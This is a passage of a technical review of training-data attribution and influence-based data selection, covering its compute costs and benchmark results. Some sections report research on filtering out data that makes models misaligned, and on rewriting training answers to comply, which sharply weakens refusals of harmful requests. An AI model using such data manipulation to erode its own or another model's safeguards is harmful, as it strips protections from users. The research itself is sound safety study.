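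Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with retraining on six combinations of dataset and small model, using images and tables of numbers. They deliberately formed groups of similar examples, the kind on which additive scores do worst. The new estimate had the highest rank correlation with the retraining results in all six cases. In one case, its correlation was 0.67 higher than the additive estimate's.

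Their method selects training data one example at a time, lowering the scores of candidates that overlap with those already chosen. They tested it by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on text, selecting a separate 5 per cent of a pool of about 270,000 instructions for each task. The table gives test scores averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Random | Additive influence | LESS | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
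| GSM8K (maths) | 46.8 | 19.4 | 41.8 | 52.7 |
| AQuA (maths) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 30.9 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.5 | 48.7 | 62.1 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 79.9 |
| Average | 63.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 | 66.9 |

Additive influence did worse than random selection on six of the seven tasks, although the gap was very small on PIQA and ECQA. LESS did better than random selection on four tasks, but a score of 8.8 on AQuA lowered its average. That score is below chance, since AQuA questions have five options, and the model may have learned the wrong answer format.

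Comparing the second and last columns suggests that redundancy is a serious problem for additive selection. But the extra term includes each example's interaction with itself, so it also penalises examples that would move the parameters a long way. Some of the improvement could therefore come from avoiding examples with very large gradients, even if they are not redundant. A version with only the self-interactions would separate the two effects. The result also matters for vision-language models, because the voting rule in ICONS scores each candidate independently of the others and so does nothing to exclude near-duplicates.

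### When filtering does nothing

A developer may want to remove an unwanted habit by deleting the examples that caused it. Rosser and Lee tested this in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), using OLMo 3 7B, a text-only model that they fine-tuned with LoRA on about 25,000 examples. They studied seven behaviours, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored the examples with EK-FAC, two methods based on activations and a language model that read each example, then removed the highest-scoring 10 or 25 per cent and retrained.

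For most behaviours, filtering worked no better than removing random examples. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the documents contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling", yet removing a tenth of the data did not stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid. The main exception was refusing harmful requests, which filtering reduced.

The researchers also ran a control experiment where they knew the source of the behaviour. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model behave badly in general, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then removed half the data. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

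| Method of removal | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7 |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9 |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2 |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1 |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7 |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0 |

Filtering can work when the cause is concentrated in one part of the data, although EK-FAC was barely better than random filtering here. EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than the activation method did but had less effect on the model, so it may have missed the most harmful ones.

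The other behaviours probably have no such concentrated cause. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, most of these behaviours still appeared, some more weakly, but refusal did not increase. Their best guess is that the model had already learned to act as an assistant before fine-tuning, and that almost any assistant-style data brings out all of these behaviours. If so, deleting any tenth of the data would have about the same effect, and no ranking could do better than a random one. Filtering would then fail even with accurate scores, so we could learn little about their accuracy from that failure.

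### Rewriting answers instead of deleting them

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, kept the influential examples but changed what a model learns from them. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on text only. The target behaviour was abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They scored the training data with EK-FAC and selected the 2.5 per cent of examples predicted to help abstention most, and an equal number predicted to harm it most.

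One of the supposedly helpful examples pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal. One of the harmful examples is a confident answer to a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?"

For each set, the researchers retrained the model after deleting the examples, doubling their weight or replacing their answers. Deletion and extra weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and changing the weight further did not help. Rewriting the answers as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as direct answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

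To a first approximation, deleting an example removes its influence, while rewriting it also adds the influence of the new version. If the original answer has a score of 0.2 and the new one has a score of 1.5, deletion changes the total by −0.2 and rewriting changes it by 1.3. Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with the new abstaining answers and found that the harmful examples' scores changed sign. But rewriting an answer is a large change, and they caution that its effect does not test the original influence prediction. Their results suggest that the scores were more reliable for finding questions relevant to abstention than for predicting the direction of each example's effect.

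A second experiment with OLMo2-7B targeted refusals of harmful requests. The table compares the supposedly most helpful examples with random ones on two safety tests, where higher scores are better.

| Change to the examples | HarmBench: helpful | HarmBench: random | WildGuard: helpful | WildGuard: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| Double weight | 0.816 | 0.853 | 0.924 | 0.935 |
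| Deletion | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.947 | 0.921 |
| Answers rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.952 | 0.917 |
| Answers rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 | 0.514 | 0.677 |

Doubling the weight of the helpful examples should have raised both scores, but both fell. Rewriting had the intended effect in both directions, though weakening the model's refusals was much easier than strengthening them, partly because the scores were already high.

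Rewriting the answers to refuse lowered the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252. The researchers interpret this drop as excessive refusal. However, rewriting the same examples to comply also gave a score of 0.252, which excessive refusal cannot easily explain.

Rewriting also requires a clear alternative answer, which is simple to provide for abstention and refusal but less so for a skill such as reading charts. It also does not always work. When Rosser and Lee removed bold type from training documents, their model used bold just as often. However, this was one informal test, and it removed examples of bold without teaching the model to avoid it.

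### Methods that disagree

If influence methods all approximated the same quantity well, they would rank examples similarly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven text-only models fine-tuned with LoRA for five tasks. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models and shared words. For each combination of model and task, the paper compares the methods' scores for 1,000 random documents.

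Rankings agreed moderately within a family of methods and very little between families, with a negligible correlation between gradient and embedding methods. This pattern held across models and tasks, so it probably does not depend on one unusual dataset. Keyword search often grouped documents by repeated phrases in their prompts, while gradients and embeddings grouped them more by the structure of the task or the type of response.

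The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods belonged to the same family. They argue that two methods can agree on pairs of documents even when their full rankings are almost uncorrelated, for example when one gradient method uses the Hessian and the other does not.

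This argument has a mathematical problem. Kendall's tau, one of the correlation measures used, is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of zero means the rankings agree on half of the pairs, no better than chance. The prediction test can still give a high result because it fits the direction of the relationship separately for each query, so it treats even exactly opposite rankings as perfectly predictable. High accuracy with a near-zero average correlation most likely means that the direction varies between queries. A developer who replaced one method with the other would then sometimes select the worst examples instead of the best.

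The study did not include retraining, so neither kind of agreement shows which method is right. It does show that we can infer little about one family of methods from evidence for another. The MUCS experiments found similar disagreement for image generators.

### What multimodal models still need

For models that match images with text, the best retraining evidence is TRAK's removal experiment on MS COCO. For image generators, several teams have removed highly ranked images and retrained, and others have measured the LDS. The evidence is weaker for vision-language models because the tests of TIVE, ICONS and CADC compared only benchmark scores. Very different subsets can produce similar scores, so these tests do not show whether the influence scores correctly predicted the effect of each example, or even of each group.

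We first need to measure how much a vision-language model's scores vary between runs on the same data. Suppose we want to test whether LLaVA-1.5 learned to read charts from its 80,000 book-cover examples. If ChartQA scores have a standard deviation of one point between runs, we could detect a drop of about 1.3 points by comparing five runs with the book covers and five without. One run with them and one without would not be enough, since even the gap between training on the whole pool and on a random fifth of it was only 2.4 points.

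An LDS test would be feasible on a smaller pool. With a tenth of LLaVA-665K, each half-size subset would have about 33,000 examples, and training on it would take roughly an hour on an eight-GPU machine. Training on a hundred subsets with five seeds each would take about three weeks. This would test the scores for short fine-tuning runs, and a few larger runs could check whether the results hold for the full pool.

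Researchers could also repeat the grammar study's design for a skill such as reading charts. They would compare removing the most influential examples with removing random examples that come from the same sources and have answers of similar length and format. Removing a third group, chosen by image similarity, would show whether the gradients improve on a simple search.

Multimodal data also allows an experiment that text-only data does not. Researchers could keep an influential example's question and answer, swap its picture for an unrelated one, and retrain the model. If the swap hurt the model's chart reading as much as deleting the example, the picture would be essential to what the example taught. If the swap made no difference, the model had probably learned from the words alone.

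## Whether selection by influence repays its cost

Developers select training data mainly to save compute, so the compute used for selection must be subtracted from the saving. Calculating a model's loss on an example takes one forward pass. The backward pass, which turns the loss into a gradient, takes about twice as much compute, so computing a gradient takes about as much as three forward passes. Training on an example also takes one forward and one backward pass, so scoring a whole pool with the target model's gradients takes about as much compute as training that model on the pool once.

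Influence-based selection saves no compute on a single training run if the full-size model computes the gradients. A developer who scores the pool and then trains on the best fifth uses about 1.2 times the compute of training on everything, plus the warm-up. Selection can be worthwhile only if a smaller model computes the gradients, several runs share them, or the selected data produces a better model than the whole pool.

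### Break-even points for text-only models

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, measured this trade-off on text-only models. They fine-tuned more than 600 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 100 per cent of a pool of 96 million tokens, using three to five seeds per setting. They tested them on academic questions (MMLU), hard reasoning problems (BBH) and instruction following (IFEval).

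Besides random selection, they compared four methods. BM25 keyword search and a small embedding model find examples that resemble the target. The perplexity method ranks examples by a language model's loss on them, and LESS uses gradients. Perplexity and LESS used a 7-billion-parameter model for scoring, whatever the size of the model to be trained. Based on their compute counts, scoring takes the following percentages of the compute for one training pass over the whole pool.

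| Method | Training a 7B model | Training a 13B model | Training a 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Embeddings | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity | 34 | 18 | 3 |
| LESS | 184 | 98 | 17 |

The LESS figures rest on its published running times. Counting three forward passes at each of its four checkpoints would more than double them.

LESS consistently gave the best results when only the compute for the final training run was counted. When the compute for selecting the data was included, BM25 and embeddings did better than perplexity and LESS at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Perplexity and LESS did better only at 70 billion parameters, and only with more than 5 per cent of the data.

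To estimate where the break-even point lies, Yin and Rush modelled the test score as

P = P₀ + (P̄ − P₀)(1 − exp(−λ C / C_all))

Here C is the compute for selection and training together, C_all the compute for training on everything, P₀ the score before training and P̄ the highest score that training can reach. The constant λ describes how quickly a method's performance improves with compute. Gradient-based selection may have a large λ, but performance can start to improve only after the scoring is finished. With a 7-billion-parameter target model, scoring alone takes 1.84 C_all, which is more compute than ordinary training on the whole pool.

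Because C includes the compute used for scoring, the formula wrongly predicts some improvement before any training. Yin and Rush let P₀ vary between methods when they fit the curves, which can compensate for this error. Their fits to the two smaller models suggest that selecting data by perplexity is worth the compute when the trained model is about five times as large as the scoring model, and that LESS is worth it at about ten times. The 70-billion-parameter results are consistent with these estimates. But Yin and Rush tested no models between 13 and 70 billion parameters, so LESS could become worthwhile at a ratio well below ten.

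A developer who trains a separate model for each of several tasks can also reduce the compute per task by reusing one set of training gradients. With 7-billion-parameter models, LESS matched the most efficient alternatives once ten tasks shared the gradients on MMLU and BBH, or five on IFEval. With 13-billion-parameter models, it took five tasks on MMLU and BBH, and two on IFEval. The ten benchmarks in ICONS don't divide the compute in this way, because they all contribute to a single training set.

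### The compute bill for ICONS

ICONS also used a 7-billion-parameter model for both scoring the data and the main training runs, which is an unfavourable case for gradient-based selection. Wu and colleagues report that the warm-up on 5 per cent of LLaVA-665K took 0.75 hours on eight L40 GPUs. At that rate, training on the whole pool would take 120 GPU-hours. Computing the gradients took about an hour on 100 A6000 GPUs, and the voting took less than a minute on one L40.

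If the two types of GPU are treated as equal, selection took 106 GPU-hours and training on the selected fifth would add 24, for a total of 130, slightly more than the 120 for training on everything. Selection can still finish quickly, because each example's gradient is independent of the others, which makes the work easy to spread over many machines.

Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2025) arrived at a similar ratio in *CoIDO* by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of examples. They estimated that ICONS takes 12.6 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations each) and full training takes 10.2. The ICONS figure seems to include training on the selected fifth of the examples.

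Yan and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 on the subset that Wu and colleagues had released. The model reached a Rel. of 97.1 per cent, compared with the 98.6 originally reported and 95.1 for random selection. This comparison is not neutral, because Yan and colleagues propose a rival method, CoIDO, and report 98.2 per cent for it.

About 1.0 of the missing 1.5 points comes from VizWiz, where the model trained on the ICONS subset scored 45.5 instead of 50.1. VizWiz had also accounted for much of ICONS's original lead over random selection. Yan and colleagues suspect that undisclosed differences in evaluation caused the drop. They had to replace the language model that grades LLaVA-Bench, but the ICONS score on that benchmark rose slightly, so the new grader did not cause the drop. Variation between training runs might also explain it.

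ICONS still beat random selection by 2.0 points in the rerun. With the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, Yan and colleagues found that it led by 1.7 points (95.7 versus 94.0).

### How many runs repay the gradients

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that compute is the main limitation of ICONS. They argue that most of the scoring work needs to be done only once, because developers can store the gradients and reuse them for new targets and later models.

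Whether selection saves compute depends on the number of training runs. Based on the exaFLOP figures, if one run on the full dataset takes 1 unit of compute, selection takes about 1.04 units and each run on the selected fifth takes 0.2. For n runs, ICONS takes about 1.04 + 0.2n units and full training takes n. ICONS therefore uses less total compute from the second run onward, provided the developer accepts a slightly worse model.

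However, training on a random fifth of the data also takes only 0.2 of a full run's compute, and it needs no selection. The developer could instead use the compute that ICONS needs for gradients to train on more random data. Spread over n runs, it would let each run train on a random share of 0.2 + 1.04/n. ICONS breaks even when its fifth performs as well as this larger random subset.

No published result gives that point directly, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose Rel. rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the random share, from the score for a random fifth to 100 per cent for the whole pool. Yin and Rush fit their most efficient results with a curve of the same shape. The estimates are then:

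| Assumed lead of ICONS over a random fifth | Random share needed to match ICONS | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 points (original paper) | 58% | 3 |
| 2.0 points (rerun) | 39% | 6 |
| 0.66 points | 25% | about 20 |

The last row uses the small lead that the *CLIVO* experiments found on a newer model and assumes the gap between random and full data is the same as for LLaVA-1.5.

A team that tries many model variants on one dataset could easily reach six runs. But the runs have to share the same pool, and the gradients have to remain useful as the model changes. Adding a target requires only new validation gradients, but any new candidate data has to be scored. Developers who download the released ICONS subset don't have to run the selection themselves.

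The case for ICONS is stronger with the 60 per cent subset, because training on it produced a slightly better model than training on the whole pool. Each run on the subset saves 0.4 of a full training run, which would make up for the compute used in selection by the third run. The performance result comes from the original paper, and the rerun covered only the 20 per cent subset.

### Cheaper selectors

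Several methods for vision-language models avoid computing a gradient for every example:

- COINCIDE clusters examples by the internal activations of a 2-billion-parameter model, then samples according to each cluster's density and how well it transfers to others.
- CoIDO trains a small scoring network alongside the target model on a random fifth of the pool, and the network learns to favour difficult examples without neglecting any cluster.
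- Wu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ScalSelect*, average the image features that the instruction attends to most in the language model's first layer, and keep the examples that contribute most to the main directions of variation.
- Dong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *OnceSelect*, train a small classifier to recognise clusters of CLIP features, and favour examples about which it is unsure while avoiding near-duplicates.
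- Hong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DICS*, favour examples where the image helps the model predict the answer and the answer helps it predict the instruction, then choose a varied subset of them.

The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the ICONS rerun for comparison. The smaller pool is LLaVA-665K without its 40,000 text-only conversations.

| Method | Pool | Share kept | Measures | Random, Rel. (%) | Method, Rel. (%) |
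|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICONS (rerun) | 665,000 | 20% | 10 | 95.1 | 97.1 |
| COINCIDE | 665,000 | 20% | 10 | 95.1 | 97.4 |
| CoIDO | 665,000 | 20% | 10 | 95.1 | 98.2 |
| ScalSelect | 625,000 | 16% | 9 | 95.7 | 97.9 |
| OnceSelect | 625,000 | 15% | 9 | 95.7 | 99.2 |
| DICS | 665,000 | 25% | 12 | 96.7 | 101.4 |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods strictly, because the pools, budgets and benchmarks differ. The same method can do well in one comparison and poorly in another. COINCIDE beats random selection by 2.3 points in CoIDO's comparison, 1.2 in ScalSelect's and 0.2 in DICS's. Selection by CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its text, is 3.9 points below random selection in CoIDO's comparison but 2.0 points above it in DICS's.

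Tuning may also have raised some of the scores. OnceSelect reached 99.2 per cent with 128 clusters but only 97.2 to 98.2 per cent with 32, 64 or 256. Keeping more data also lowered its result, to 98.2 per cent with a fifth of the pool and 98.9 per cent with a quarter. So the default setting is the best of those tested, on the same benchmarks used for the headline result. One of these is the erratic cognition half of MME, where the selected data gave 113 per cent of the full-data score. Without it, OnceSelect averages 97.5 per cent.

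The reduction in compute is clearer than the ranking, at least for some of the methods. OnceSelect took 0.68 GPU-hours on an A6000, including training the classifier. The ICONS gradients took about 100 on the same type of GPU, nearly 150 times as long. Once Dong and colleagues had trained the classifier, selecting from another dataset of about 180,000 examples took 0.05 GPU-hours. OnceSelect also doesn't use the answers, so a developer could use it to decide which examples to send to annotators. Influence scores require the answers, because the gradient is calculated from them.

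Yan and colleagues put the total compute for CoIDO at 4.2 exaFLOPs and for COINCIDE at 4.9, both less than half the total for full training. But CoIDO also uses DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, to rate the examples' text. Its total appears to exclude this step, so CoIDO probably uses considerably more compute than reported.

ScalSelect needs no backward pass and uses only the first layer of the language model, so in principle its forward pass can stop there. DICS calculates four losses per example, which takes four forward passes, while a gradient takes only about as much compute as three. One of the four passes is shorter because it leaves out the image, but DICS still doesn't clearly use less compute than scoring with gradients. However, it doesn't need validation examples from the target benchmarks.

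Selectors that don't depend on the target model are also easier to reuse. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a much newer model, on the subset they had selected for LLaVA-1.5. It reached 105.7 per cent of full-data performance, compared with 98.0 per cent for random selection. But the model had already learned to follow instructions before this training, and they do not report its earlier scores. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, it scored 66.0 after training on the whole pool and 85.8 after training on the subset. Training on the whole pool may have damaged an existing skill, so the subset's advantage could partly come from doing less damage.

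### What gradients predict better than cheaper measures

Computing gradients is worthwhile only if it selects more useful data than measures that need less compute. Nayak and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study of text-only models. They separated the choice of how to represent examples from the choice of rule for selecting them, which most papers combine.

One study compared LESS gradients with the base model's hidden states and with embeddings from a small sentence encoder. For each representation, the researchers sorted the candidate training examples into ten groups by distance from the target examples, then trained Llama-2-7B separately on 500 examples from each group. If a representation captures what the model needs to learn, training on the nearest group should give the lowest loss on the target examples.

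This was true of the gradients on all five tasks, and the loss generally rose with distance. With hidden states and embeddings, loss was weakly related to distance, and sometimes the farthest group gave the lowest loss. The gradients predicted target loss just as well with other models and with a newer candidate pool.

Task scores tracked gradient distance less consistently than loss did. With Llama-2-7B, groups nearer by gradient distance tended to score higher on four of the five tasks. But the nearest group by embeddings outscored the nearest group by gradients on four tasks, despite a much higher loss. This may be because the loss covers every token of a reference answer, while a test usually checks only whether the final answer is right.

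In another experiment, Nayak and colleagues kept the selection rule the same and increased the number of selected examples from 500 to 10,000. Selecting with gradients worked best on three tasks and selecting with hidden states worked best on maths, while random selection was competitive on coding when more examples were selected. With the newer pool, hidden states and embeddings matched or beat gradients on task scores. In some settings, models fine-tuned on data chosen by even the strongest methods did no better than the model without fine-tuning, a comparison that many selection papers omit.

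Random selection often catches up as the budget grows, partly because any two large subsets of the same pool must overlap. Nayak and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the advantage of a subset chosen to match the target. The limit's leading term shrinks in proportion to B^(−1/d), where B is the number of examples in the budget and d is the number of dimensions in the representations. LESS uses 8,192 dimensions, so going from 500 to 10,000 examples would reduce this term by only 0.04 per cent. The theorem therefore gives little guidance on how soon random selection catches up, although the data may effectively vary in far fewer dimensions, which would make the term shrink faster.

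How useful the gradients are also depends on the selection rule. At larger budgets, rules based on optimal transport, which match the selected examples to the targets as a group, tended to do better than taking the nearest examples, though this again depended on the pool. Changing the rule takes little compute once the gradients exist, so a developer can try several.

Smaller scoring models save more computation. Nayak and colleagues report that even models with 135 million parameters can select examples for larger ones with far less computation. Such a model is about 50 times smaller than Llama-2-7B, well beyond the tenfold ratio that Yin and Rush estimated. CADC applies the same idea to vision-language models. Computing its gradients at four checkpoints takes about 15 per cent as much computation as one pass with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

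### When influence-based selection is worth using

A developer who plans a single run and has enough compute to train on the whole pool should usually do that. If the pool is too large, training on a random subset is a sensible first test. The gap between its score and the full-data score shows roughly how much selection could recover, unless some of the data is harmful. For a random fifth of LLaVA-665K, the gap is four to five points. If the gap is only a point or two, computing gradients is unlikely to be worthwhile. If it is larger, a selector such as OnceSelect or ScalSelect takes little compute to try first.

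Using gradients to select data is reasonable when a model at least ten times smaller can compute them, or when many runs will reuse them. It is most promising for a narrow target with representative examples and a small budget, because random selection is weakest there. The selection rule must also account for redundancy, since adding up influence scores without doing so can do worse than choosing at random.

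Selecting data with gradients can also be justified when compute for the final run is fixed. A team might have many scattered GPUs that can score examples independently, but only a short period on the connected machines it needs to train a large model. Yin and Rush's results favour LESS in that situation, because only compute for the final run is scarce.

A developer may also want to remove wrong labels, or examples that make a model behave badly, rather than save compute. The developer would then weigh the compute needed for scoring against the harm from leaving them in. Measures that need little compute can miss such examples when they look harmless, as Kowal and colleagues' fast activation filter sometimes did with wrong maths solutions.
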